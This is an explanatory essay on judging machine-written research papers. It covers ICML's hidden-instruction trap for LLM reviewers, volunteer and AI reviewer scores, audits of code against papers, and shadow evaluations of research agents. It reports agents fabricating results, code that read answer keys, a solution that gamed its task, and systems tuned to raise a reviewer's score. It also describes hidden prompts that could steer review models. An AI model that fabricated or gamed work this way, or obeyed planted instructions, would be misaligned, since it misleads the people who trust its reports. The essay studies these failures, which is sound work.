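The organisers then set a trap, which *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. For each submission, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review was very unlikely to contain both phrases by chance. A person also checked each flagged review, in case the referee had noticed the instruction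 and mentioned it.

The trap detected LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use an LLM. For 51 of them, it detected LLM use in more than half of their reviews. ICML deleted the 795 reviews and desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers had broken the agreement, regardless of the papers' quality.

The 795 reviews made up about 1% of the total, but rule-breaking was almost certainly more common than that. The total includes reviews under Policy B, which allowed some LLM use, so the share under Policy A must be higher. News of the trap was also public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say that it may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave the PDF to an LLM and copied out the answer. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of the reviews at a 2025 AI conference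 were probably AI-generated, but that estimate covers all machine-written reviews, whether or not they broke a rule.

It is less clear that AI use changes the outcome. Voss (2026), in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*, reports on a study of 24,661 ICML submissions in which average scores under the two policies differed by only 0.002 points. Either the permitted help made little difference or many people ignored the rules. Nearly equal averages also don't show whether the right papers scored well, since a referee who reads carefully and one who pastes in a machine's opinion could give the same average score while favoring different papers.

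In trials of the trap shortly before the deadline, the hidden instructions worked on most models more than 80% of the time. An author could use the same trick to request a favourable review, and an automated paper-writing system optimised for acceptance might conceivably learn to do it. A test based on peer review would then count fooling a referee's chatbot as a research achievement.

Human referees also miss faults. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found that about 300 papers at language processing conferences cited nonexistent work. Half were at EMNLP 2025, a major conference in the field, which had accepted more than 100 of them for its main programme or for Findings, its second tier of publication. An invented reference is one of the easier faults to check, since a reader only has to look it up. If so many papers with this fault pass review, acceptance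 is poor evidence that a machine-written paper is free of subtler ones.

### What a developer would need to disclose

An acceptance could still be good evidence if the developer published enough about how it came about, most importantly a complete list of submissions, including rejections and papers sent to more than one venue. Ideally the developer would register in advance how many papers the system will submit and the rule for choosing them, for example the first 60 that the system completes. If conferences accepted 20 of those 60, the 95% confidence interval for the system's acceptance rate would run from about 22% to 47%, narrow enough to compare with the rate for human authors.

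Besides the details that any verdict needs, such as the model and the amount of human help, the disclosure would cover the following:

- the grounds on which people discarded ideas, runs and drafts;
- any human checks that led to no changes, and who wrote the rebuttal;
- the venue's acceptance rate, all the referees' scores, and whether a meta-review took place;
- what the referees knew about machine authorship, and whether they were allowed to use LLMs;
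- the code, data and logs, so that outsiders can look for faults like the 57% overlap.

The AI Scientist's team disclosed most of this for its three papers, which makes such detailed criticism of the experiment possible. Intology disclosed the human contributions to Zochi's paper but didn't provide enough information for outsiders to check them.

The obstacle to a larger trial is the work it would impose on reviewers. At three reviews each, 60 unselected papers would require 180 reviews, and many of the papers would probably be bad. Conferences already have trouble finding qualified referees, and both teams said they submitted so few papers partly to spare reviewers. A developer could pay specialists to review the papers outside any conference, mixing in human-written papers to keep the reviewers blind.

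## Scoring large batches of papers and checking the code behind them

Analemma came close to such a trial in the spring of 2026. It had published all 166 papers from the first public run of FARS, and it recruited volunteers to review them outside any conference. The volunteers reviewed 140 of the papers, but no human-written papers were mixed in.

Of the 140 FARS papers reviewed, 16 averaged 6 out of 10, the acceptance threshold on the scale the volunteers used. If Analemma had shown only those 16, FARS would have seemed to always write acceptable papers. The whole output shows how often it does, and therefore what an acceptable paper costs. At about $1,120 each, the 140 papers cost roughly $157,000, or $9,800 for each of the 16.

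### What the reviewers made of FARS

Tang and colleagues received 583 applications and chose 88 reviewers, all of whom had reviewed papers before. Most were PhD students, and about four in five had reviewed more than 20 papers. They picked papers in their own fields, with at most three reviewers per paper, and 55 of them submitted at least one review. They used ICLR's rating scale, which allowed only 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The instructions were more generous than a conference's, since reviewers were not to mark a paper down for being short, and a rigorous refutation of a sensible hypothesis counted as a full contribution.

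Of the 282 reviews, 23 gave a 0, 121 gave a 2, 88 gave a 4 and 50 gave a 6. Nobody gave an 8 or a 10, and the mean was 3.17. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 papers that ICLR had rejected in 2025, which human referees had given an average score of 5.02. The panels and instructions differed, so this is only a rough comparison, but the typical FARS paper seems to be well below the typical ICLR reject.

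No reviewer gave more than a 6, so a paper could average 6 only if all its reviewers gave it a 6. Of the 16 papers that did, 14 had a single reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with two or three reviews. If the 50 sixes had been assigned to papers at random, about two of those 95 would still have received only sixes, so the reviews can't be used to identify a group of papers that specialists agree are good enough.

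At least three more papers came close, with ratings of 6, 6 and 4. One reported that the gains from an existing technique, Attention Sorting, were not explained by correcting a language model's bias towards certain positions in its input. Reviewers praised it as a clear, falsifiable negative result. Analemma designed FARS to produce narrow studies like this one, which is probably representative of the system's best work.

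Reviewers rated the writing higher than the research, giving the papers an average of 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution on a scale of 1 to 4. An LLM that sorted the written comments found complaints about the experiments in 93% of reviews, including every review that gave a 6. Reviewers most often wanted more datasets or evidence that a result would hold in other settings.

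Unlike conference referees, the volunteers could also see each paper's code, logs and raw results, and were told to check the text against them. They formally flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers (28%), including invented methods or comparisons, fabricated results and nonexistent references. These flags appeared in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a 0 but only 2% of those that gave a 6. The true share of papers with problems may well be higher, since 45 papers had only one reviewer. For one of the papers rated 6, 6 and 4, only one of the three reviewers raised concerns about the code, logs and data.

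Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the panel was not an independent conference committee. The reviewers knew that a machine had written every paper, which may have made some of them harsher and others more lenient. Without scores for human papers, we can't tell which effect was stronger. Two of the named reviewers work at Analemma and co-wrote the FARS paper. Reviewers reported using an LLM for 210 of the 282 reviews, mostly for polishing and summarising. They disagreed about as much as referees at major conferences do, so the 45 papers with only one review are a particular concern. Of those 45 reviews, 14 (31%) gave a 6, compared with 36 of the other 237 (15%). The count of 16 acceptable papers is therefore probably too high.

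### How an AI reviewer works, and how often it is wrong

The FARS reviews took 55 people about three weeks. An AI reviewer, an LLM system that scores papers as a conference referee would, can review far more papers, and developers increasingly rely on such systems to judge their output. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer is a good example because Lu and colleagues published its error rates.

It carries out the system's self-review phase, in which five separate reviews lead to one decision. It runs on o4-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, and follows the NeurIPS instructions for referees. Using five reviews evens out random variation, but it can't correct a bias they all share, such as scoring confident prose too highly.

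To calibrate an AI reviewer, its developers run it on papers whose fate they already know. Lu and colleagues used ICLR papers, since ICLR makes its rejections public as well as its acceptances. A model may have seen the decisions on older papers during training, so they tested it separately on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. Two error rates matter. The false-acceptance rate is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would accept, and the false-rejection rate is the share of accepted papers that it would reject. Balanced accuracy combines them:

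balanced accuracy = 1 − (false-acceptance rate + false-rejection rate) / 2

A coin toss scores 50%. The human figures below come from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, with one committee's decisions treated as correct and the other's as predictions.

| Reviewer | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 66% |

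The balanced accuracies are equal because the human committee and the Automated Reviewer make opposite kinds of errors. The human committee rejected many papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. Lu and colleagues note that the comparison is inexact because the papers came from different conferences.

This difference matters a lot for machine-written papers, because most of them are weak. If a system produced 100 papers that ICLR would reject, then at the rates above a human committee would accept about 17 of them and the Automated Reviewer about 52. The developer could truthfully announce that most of the papers had passed a reviewer with human-level accuracy.

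If a fraction q of the batch is good enough for the conference, the expected acceptance rate is 0.52 + 0.31q under the Automated Reviewer and 0.17 + 0.31q under the human committee. In a batch of 100, ten good papers would raise the Automated Reviewer's expected acceptances from 52 to about 55, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The false-acceptance rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.62. Papers much worse than the usual ICLR reject would presumably pass less often, though fluent papers with bad experiments might pass more often.

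The same rates show how much to trust a single verdict. The Automated Reviewer is 1.6 times as likely to accept a good paper as a weak one (0.83/0.52), while the human committee is 2.8 times as likely (0.48/0.17). For rejections, the Automated Reviewer is 2.8 times as likely to reject a weak paper as a good one, and the committee 1.6 times. A bad review from a lenient AI reviewer is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. *MLReplicate* (2026) reports bad reviews of this kind. It put 37 papers from several research systems through the three AI reviewers used at ICAIS 2025, and no system averaged more than 2 out of 4 on the dimensions the reviewers scored.

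An AI reviewer can still be useful for comparing versions of one system, because leniency that affects every version equally cancels out. Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with a series of LLMs and found that newer models produced higher-scoring papers. But some of that rise could come from more persuasive writing, which a reviewer who can't see the code would find hard to distinguish from better research.

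### ScientistTwo and papers that outscore accepted ones

Nam and colleagues make the boldest claim based on AI reviewers, about Google's ScientistTwo. The system takes the problem and code from a paper accepted at a leading conference, looks for a method that beats the published one, and writes up the result. It succeeded on 86 of 107 problems. Each problem took two to three days and cost an average of $3,765.

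Two AI reviewers, ScholarPeer and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, scored the papers. ScholarPeer also reviews drafts while ScientistTwo is working, and the system runs extra experiments and revises the text until ScholarPeer gives at least 8 or the rounds run out. High scores from ScholarPeer are therefore partly a result of revising the papers to raise them. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer is the better test because it had no part in the revisions.

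On the problems taken from ICML, the first round of revision raised the average score from ScholarPeer from 5.2 to 6.9, and the second raised it to 7.6. The Stanford reviewer's average rose from 5.6 to 5.8 and then fell to 5.7. But the share of papers the Stanford reviewer accepted rose from 49% to 73% after the first round, so some of the improvement carried over to a reviewer whose scores the system was not trying to raise. The second round seems to have improved only ScholarPeer's score.

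The Stanford reviewer's averages for ScientistTwo's papers and for the accepted papers that supplied the problems were as follows:

| Source of the problems | Accepted human papers | ScientistTwo papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 5.2 (5 papers) | 5.4 (4 papers) |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5.5 (38 papers) | 5.6 (33 papers) |
| ICML 2026, spotlight papers | 6.1 (64 papers) | 5.7 (49 papers) |

ScientistTwo's leads in the first two rows are small enough to be chance. In the largest group, it clearly trailed the human papers, which ICML had singled out as especially good. The averages also leave out the 21 problems on which the system failed. The Stanford reviewer accepted 62 papers, which is 72% of those finished but 58% of the 107 attempts.

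Zhang and colleagues at Cornell University tested the same Stanford reviewer on 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2025. On average, human referees had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones (6.54 against 5.02), while the AI reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher (5.59 against 5.34). The Cornell team also classified the AI's written reviews as favourable or not, and found that 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones had favourable reviews. They concluded that nobody should rely on the AI reviewer alone.

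ScientistTwo's 72% is closer to the rate for accepted papers than to the rate for rejected ones, which suggests that its manuscripts resemble accepted work. Nine experienced human reviewers also compared 33 of its papers with accepted papers written by humans. They rated the two groups equal overall, with ScientistTwo's papers slightly worse on method and better on breadth of experiments. These ratings are better evidence than the AI scores, but the panel was small and did not decide whether to accept or reject the papers.

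### What changes when reviewers see the code

Zhang and colleagues also generated papers to find out how much a reviewer misses by reading only the manuscript. Their scaffold, ResearchArena, gives an ordinary coding agent a topic and brief guidelines, then lets it do the whole study on its own. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each.

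The Stanford reviewer scored the manuscripts. The three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code and logs. Finally, two members of the Cornell team inspected each paper and its artifacts.

| Agent | Score from manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Paper contradicts artifacts | Faulty references | Experiments too limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
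| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The last three columns give the share of papers with each fault. "Faulty references" covers wrong bibliographic details as well as sources that do not exist, so Kimi Code's 72% may include papers that cite only real sources but get some details wrong.

When only the manuscripts were scored, Claude Code's papers averaged slightly above the typical human submission to ICLR (5.42) and half a point above Codex's. That lead almost disappeared when the code was included. Codex tended to run small experiments and describe them honestly, often as pilot studies, while Claude Code wrote fuller papers but sometimes made up results when an experiment failed. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time in total, and some of its papers reported comparisons it had never run.

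Part of the drop in scores may be due to the change of reviewer, since the agents that saw the code were not the system that had scored the manuscripts. The faults found by hand do not depend on either score. The Cornell team judged, though not blind, that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. More computing power did not seem to help. When Codex repeated eight of the topics on much faster hardware, its average score with code fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

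### Human and AI scores for the same system

FARS is the best case for comparing human and AI scores because both cover most of its output. Averaged by paper, the Stanford reviewer's scores came to 5.00 and the volunteers' to 3.23. The AI scores cover 165 papers and the human scores 140, but this difference can't explain the gap. Even if the volunteers had given all 26 unreviewed papers a 6, their average would have risen only to about 3.7. A better explanation is that the volunteers were stricter and could see the code, though nobody has measured how much each contributed.

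Although the volunteers were stricter than the AI reviewer, 16 of the 140 papers (11.4%) reached the threshold with an average of 6 from them, compared with only 1.8% with the AI reviewer. The AI reviewer's scores cluster around the middle of the scale, so a system can get a respectable average from it without producing any paper that stands out. Papers with a single reviewer also account for much of the human figure.

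"Accepted by an AI reviewer" can also mean different things. Tang and colleagues counted a score of 6 or more as reaching the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues went by the text of the reviews instead, the same Stanford reviewer favoured 22% of the 102 FARS papers in their sample, only one of which had scored 6. Nam and colleagues can't have used a cutoff of 6 for ScientistTwo, because three of its four ICLR papers count as accepted although the four averaged 5.4 and barely differed from one another. Comparing ScientistTwo's 72% with the 1.8% for FARS would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between the systems.

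AI reviewers also give some papers low scores. The Stanford reviewer gave 71 papers from the first version of The AI Scientist an average of 2.29, and two papers by Zochi an average of 2.9. If one of those two is the paper that ACL accepted, the AI reviewer was much harsher on it than the human referees were.

### How to check a paper against its artifacts

None of these scores can establish that the reported experiments took place. For that, someone has to compare the paper with its code, logs and data. Before starting, the auditor should save an untouched copy of everything, so that neither the system nor the audit can alter the evidence. The check then has four parts:

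1. Rerun the code. The auditor sets up a clean environment and repeats the main experiments, fixing only trivial obstacles such as a wrong file path. Anything that changes the method would make the result useless as a check. The outcome should distinguish a result that came out differently from a run that could not take place.
2. Trace each number. Every figure in the tables should match a saved result, and every saved result should match a log of a run that produced it. It is also necessary to look for numbers that someone, or some agent, typed into the code instead of computing.
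3. Verify each citation. The auditor looks up the title, authors and venue in a database such as Semantic Scholar or CrossRef, and ideally checks that the source supports the sentence that cites it.
4. Match the method to the implementation. For each component, dataset, setting and comparison in the paper, the auditor finds the code responsible and confirms that the main program actually uses it. This is also the point at which to check that test data have not leaked into training.

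Rerunning the code is not enough, because a program can reproduce a number while doing something other than what the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the results of published AI papers by modifying their code. One report attributed a drop in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to adding a particular kind of feature to the data, but the code used a different technique.

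Checking that the code matches the method is not enough either, since the code may look right and still fail to produce the reported result. Such a failure is not always a sign of dishonesty. In another AutoSOTA project, the code matched the report, but the full experiment would not run because a file that should have contained a trained model contained a web page instead.

### What the audits found

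AutoSOTA had released 188 projects, but Shen and colleagues could audit only 96 of them. Most of the others depended on unavailable datasets or trained models, and a few lacked code or a report. These gaps matter because outsiders can't check a project's claims without the missing material.

Of the 96 auditable projects, 28 had at least one inconsistency between the report and the code. The most common were methods that differed substantially from their description (10 projects) and leaks of test data or answers (7). Only 33 projects reproduced their reported numbers, and eight of those had inconsistencies. The remaining 25 passed both checks, which is about a quarter of the auditable projects and 13% of the total. Many of the other reports may be accurate, since missing files and broken programs caused many of the failed runs.

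ScientistTwo did much better in an audit by its own developers. Nam and colleagues found that, without the system's repair agents, all 50 papers had reproducible scores, but 11 described methods that did not match the code. Nineteen of 1,840 references were false, and one solution had gamed its task. The repair agents discarded that solution and corrected the other errors, and the remaining 49 papers passed every check.

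When the method section and the code disagree, one agent reports the discrepancy and another rewrites the section to match the code. The paper then accurately describes what the program did, which is an improvement over a false description. But if the program departed from the original idea because of a mistake, the corrected paper describes the mistaken experiment, and the original idea remains untested.

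These audits covered only machine-produced work. Human researchers also publish code that does not match their papers, and without a sample of human papers audited the same way, it is hard to say how much worse the machines are. The rates also vary too much between systems for a single figure to describe. In ResearchArena, the share of papers that contradicted their artifacts ranged from 5% to 77% across systems using the same scaffold and guidelines.

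Automated auditing would make larger samples practical, but it is not yet reliable enough to replace people. Shen and colleagues compared software auditors with their own manual findings on the 96 AutoSOTA projects. Their system, ReAgent, flagged 23 of the 28 projects with inconsistencies and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. An adapted earlier method flagged all 28, but only because it flagged 94 of the 96 projects.

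## Testing agents on open research questions

An audit can confirm that a paper describes its code accurately, but the paper may still address an unimportant question or answer a good one badly. Many automated research systems, including ScientistTwo, avoid part of this difficulty by starting from a problem someone else has set.

### Improving a score and deciding what to study

When a task has a fixed scoring method, an agent can make a change, run the test, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat this hundreds of times. Agents have become very good at this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues list several demonstrations, including one where agents beat the human baseline in a search for faster ways to train a small language model.

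An open question has no score until someone makes a series of decisions. To study how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike its training data, for example, a researcher has to decide which kinds of change matter, which datasets contain them, which existing detectors to compare against, and how many failed attempts justify giving up. If someone makes these decisions for the agent, the rest of the project may well consist of improving a number, and the test no longer measures the agent's ability to make them.

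### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues, a team from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, designed the shadow evaluation to test these decisions. It has four steps:

1. Researchers with a good but still unpublished paper supply its central question, without hinting at promising approaches.
2. They help to set a budget large enough for a serious attempt.
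3. An agent works on the question and writes its own paper. It can search the web, but the original findings are not there or in its training data.
4. The original authors grade the agent's paper as if they were refereeing it for a leading conference.

These graders have spent months on the same question, so they can judge the work in more depth than a referee who has a few hours. But experts need days to grade each paper, and the team could study only two.

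Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. "Personas" was about the structure of the characters an LLM can adopt, and how far people can control them. "TabPFN" was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. Its goal was a detector for distribution shift, which occurs when new data differ systematically from the data a model learned from.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, running in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and separate credit for graphics processors. It could delegate work to subagents. One subagent reviewed drafts using a NeurIPS form and saw only the finished PDF. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewers.

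People intervened three times. They repaired a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a more readable rewrite of both papers. The original authors then gave these grades:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
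| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents did all the engineering the research required. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team's collaborators. Before the experiments, 9 of the 11 who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The graders also found a few results interesting. For example, training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave much more widely, but the Personas agent found that training on only the style of those answers did not have this effect.

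### One run from start to finish

In the TabPFN run, competent engineering still led to a strong reject. The agent began well, with hypotheses that resembled the original authors' early ideas. It then tested six approaches in small experiments and rejected all of them within the first fourteen hours.

The agent was told to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. It settled on its main finding, a negative one, about 40 hours ahead of its own schedule. It argued from six failed attempts that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Six failures would be weak evidence for such a claim even if the experiments were good, and these were seriously limited because the agent used real datasets but created most of the shifts artificially. It tried naturally shifted data only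 in a final set of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues describe this failure as poor judgment about what publishable research requires.

The agent had more than 100 hours left to start again, but it never tried a fundamentally different approach. It could have given the question to a subagent with no record of the failed attempts, but it rarely did so, even though it routinely used subagents for other work. It failed to backtrack only on the project as a whole, and it corrected smaller mistakes well. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory. When a replication on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, it rechecked the statistics and found an error.

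The paper then went through ten rounds of AI review, and each ended in a "Weak Reject". The agent's final self-review included almost the same objection as Nguyen's: "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". But the reviews mixed fatal objections like this one with many minor ones, and the agent responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. A more creative researcher might have built a stronger test of one of the rejected ideas.

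The agent also underused its time and budget. It declared the work finished 3.5 hours before the original deadline. After the extension, it submitted its final draft with two hours left and about $1,770, or 59%, of its model budget unspent, although it could check its spending at any time. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing are poor at estimating how much an agent can do in an hour.

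The last failure was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following rules that it acknowledged at the start. The paper ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have desk-rejected it. The scaffold may have caused some of this, since the OpenClaw bug forced 14 resets during the run and the agent lost accumulated context each time. But the Personas run had only five resets, and its paper was also too long. That agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five hours.

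Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had misrepresented its experiments to get a better verdict. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

The same weaknesses had appeared in a different system months earlier. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce machine learning papers with six cooperating agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI first authors. The agents lost track of context over long tasks and drifted from the planned method when it became difficult. A LessWrong summary of the paper adds that the agents declared success despite obvious failures. Opus 4.8 made nearly the opposite mistake when it treated failed experiments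 as proof of impossibility, but in both cases the agents drew conclusions that their evidence could not support.

### How much two rejections prove

Neither of the two attempts was accepted, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends up to 84%. The grades alone are therefore weak evidence of how often such an agent would fail. The logs are better evidence because the same kinds of failure appeared in two pilot runs and in a later check with a different model.

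For that check, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a dataset with a real distribution shift, which was a clear improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it made no novel contribution. It ran out of its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours to go. It had spent most of the money on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. The other agent had left most of its money unspent, so neither managed its budget well. The check makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the original failures.

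The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been biased against a different approach. I expect such bias to matter most for borderline papers, and these were far from borderline. The agents' AI reviewers, which had no competing answer, also raised many of the same objections. This is limited evidence that the graders were fair, because both papers were bad and the AI reviewers might have rejected good ones too.

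The task itself probably also contributed to the negative results, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. They published their reviews, their survey responses and the detailed logs for the one paper that was already public, so outsiders can check at least part of their interpretation.

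The test did not include people working under the same limits as the agents. The original researchers worked for months and used far more computing time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the graders objected to the choice of experiments, not to their number. This is a good reply, but many capable researchers would also fail to write a NeurIPS paper in six days. The test therefore shows that the agents fell short of a conference's standard, but not how they compare with a person given the same six days.

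Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They planned a larger round with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. By late October 2026, other researchers were using successors to some of these models, so the two rejections are best read as evidence about the agents of mid-2026.

### Agents that choose their own question

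In a shadow evaluation, people still supply the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a person sets only the research area, in one or two sentences, and the agent chooses the question. Fujimura reports every run instead of selecting the best.

The research agent, gpt-6.1-sol, follows a written procedure. It lists at least six computing technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, and works out what each one enables. It then looks for people outside computer science who could now make a judgment they couldn't make before. It writes at least twelve questions from these, and discards or revises any that can be answered from definitions alone or that don't depend on the technology. A second model criticises the best five without seeing how the agent ranked them. After the agent has chosen a question and written a draft, a reviewer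 model from another company reruns the study from its records.

Thirteen development runs suggest that the sentence or two from the human matter a great deal. When the instructions set the field as computer science, 7 of the 15 questions in one run concerned compression, storage, caching or the removal of duplicates. These topics matched the kinds of limits the instructions placed on the run, so the agent seemed to be drawing them from its own working conditions. Fujimura then removed the field, added a hint about societal problems, and told the agent not to use its resource limits as a source of ideas. In the next run, 14 of 15 questions concerned societal problems, and the agent studied monitoring drinking water for PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals.

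Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, someone who saw only the PFAS study might think the agent had its own interest in public health, when that interest came from the prompt. The procedure for forming questions is also about 2,400 words long, and much of it is a person's advice on which questions to avoid.

The agent produced a complete paper in all five evaluation runs without research advice from anyone. The experiments ran on a laptop. AI reviewers that read only the papers rated them at or near workshop level, but this is weak evidence because such reviewers can be lenient. One of the five runs was a pilot that Fujimura added to the count after seeing three of the later results, as the paper discloses.

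People give mixed ratings to machine-made questions. Fujimura cites an earlier study in which people rated LLM ideas as more novel than experts' ideas but slightly less feasible, and a follow-up in which the advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) asked people to rate LLM proposals alongside human papers from 2026. In one comparison, the proposals scored about 11 points lower overall than the human papers, which averaged about 50. The proposals scored 2 points lower on presentation and 15 points lower on "success".

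Reviewers in that comparison also labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated 46 percentage points more often than the human documents. They evidently recognised many of the AI proposals, so prejudice may explain part of the gap in marks. But prejudice alone would presumably have lowered the marks for presentation too.

### A twelve-week society of agents

In by far the largest of these experiments, 35 laboratories ran agents on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, from 19 August to 12 November 2026. The preprint about it, *A Society of AI Scientists* by Schmidgall, Ahmad and colleagues, appeared on 19 November. According to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*, 936 agents produced 936 studies. Times Higher Education quotes the preprint's statement that each agent typically led one study.

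People chose broad themes, supplied hardware and set budgets. The agents chose hypotheses, designed experiments and wrote the papers. They discussed their work in 229 chat rooms. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) says that operators were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. But the laboratories themselves reported how involved they were, and Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes that nobody had fully verified these reports.

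To compare this work with human research, the team matched 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models, made by Google, rated the texts without author information. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives the average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agent studies | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
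| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

These scores are the basis for reports that agents did more rigorous research than people. But Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The judges read only the text, not the code.

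The gap in new ideas looks much larger in a second comparison. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, against 20% of agent studies. Maier gives 90% and 20%, and says the comparison covers only continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The two accounts probably describe the same result, which would then cover only 125 of the 936 agent studies.

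The human studies in that comparison were 166 papers accepted by major conferences. Conferences select for novelty, and the agent studies had not been selected that way, so the gap of about 70 percentage points probably exaggerates the difference between agents and ordinary researchers. Still, the gap seems too large for selection to explain all of it. Maier also reports that 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies. Most agents only diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves.

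Some of the failures resemble those of the TabPFN run. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. One group of agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

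The agents were better at finding faults, if they ran the code. In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its referees, which read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but repeated the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When the editor, also an agent, read the code of three submissions, it found within 15 minutes that none of the code supported the claims made for it, and that one program had looked up the answer key. Another agent then audited its own paper, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

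This matters for other experiments in which agents build a shared body of research. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, an environment where agents read, cite and build on one another's papers after a reviewer agent accepts them. If the reviewer misses an error, later agents may build on it.

### What the laboratories measure

AI companies' evidence about automated research comes mostly from their own internal work. Kirgis and colleagues describe two claims from 2026. In June, Anthropic pointed to Claude's rising success rate, as judged by an LLM, in open-ended sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. The 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's abilities and risks does not mention this contribution.

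OpenAI and Anthropic both put forward broader measures in September 2026. OpenAI's was an "automated research intern", and Anthropic's was the share of its research and development that Claude "leads". Both are self-reported. They are hard to compare because OpenAI's is a level of ability and Anthropic's is a share of work, which can grow because the model has improved or because the company has given it more of the tasks it was already good at. Interns normally work on problems that somebody else has chosen, so a system could fully qualify as one and still fail a shadow evaluation.

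Even then, the companies' claims could still be true and important. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of that development consists of improving well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a great deal without being able to choose a good research question.

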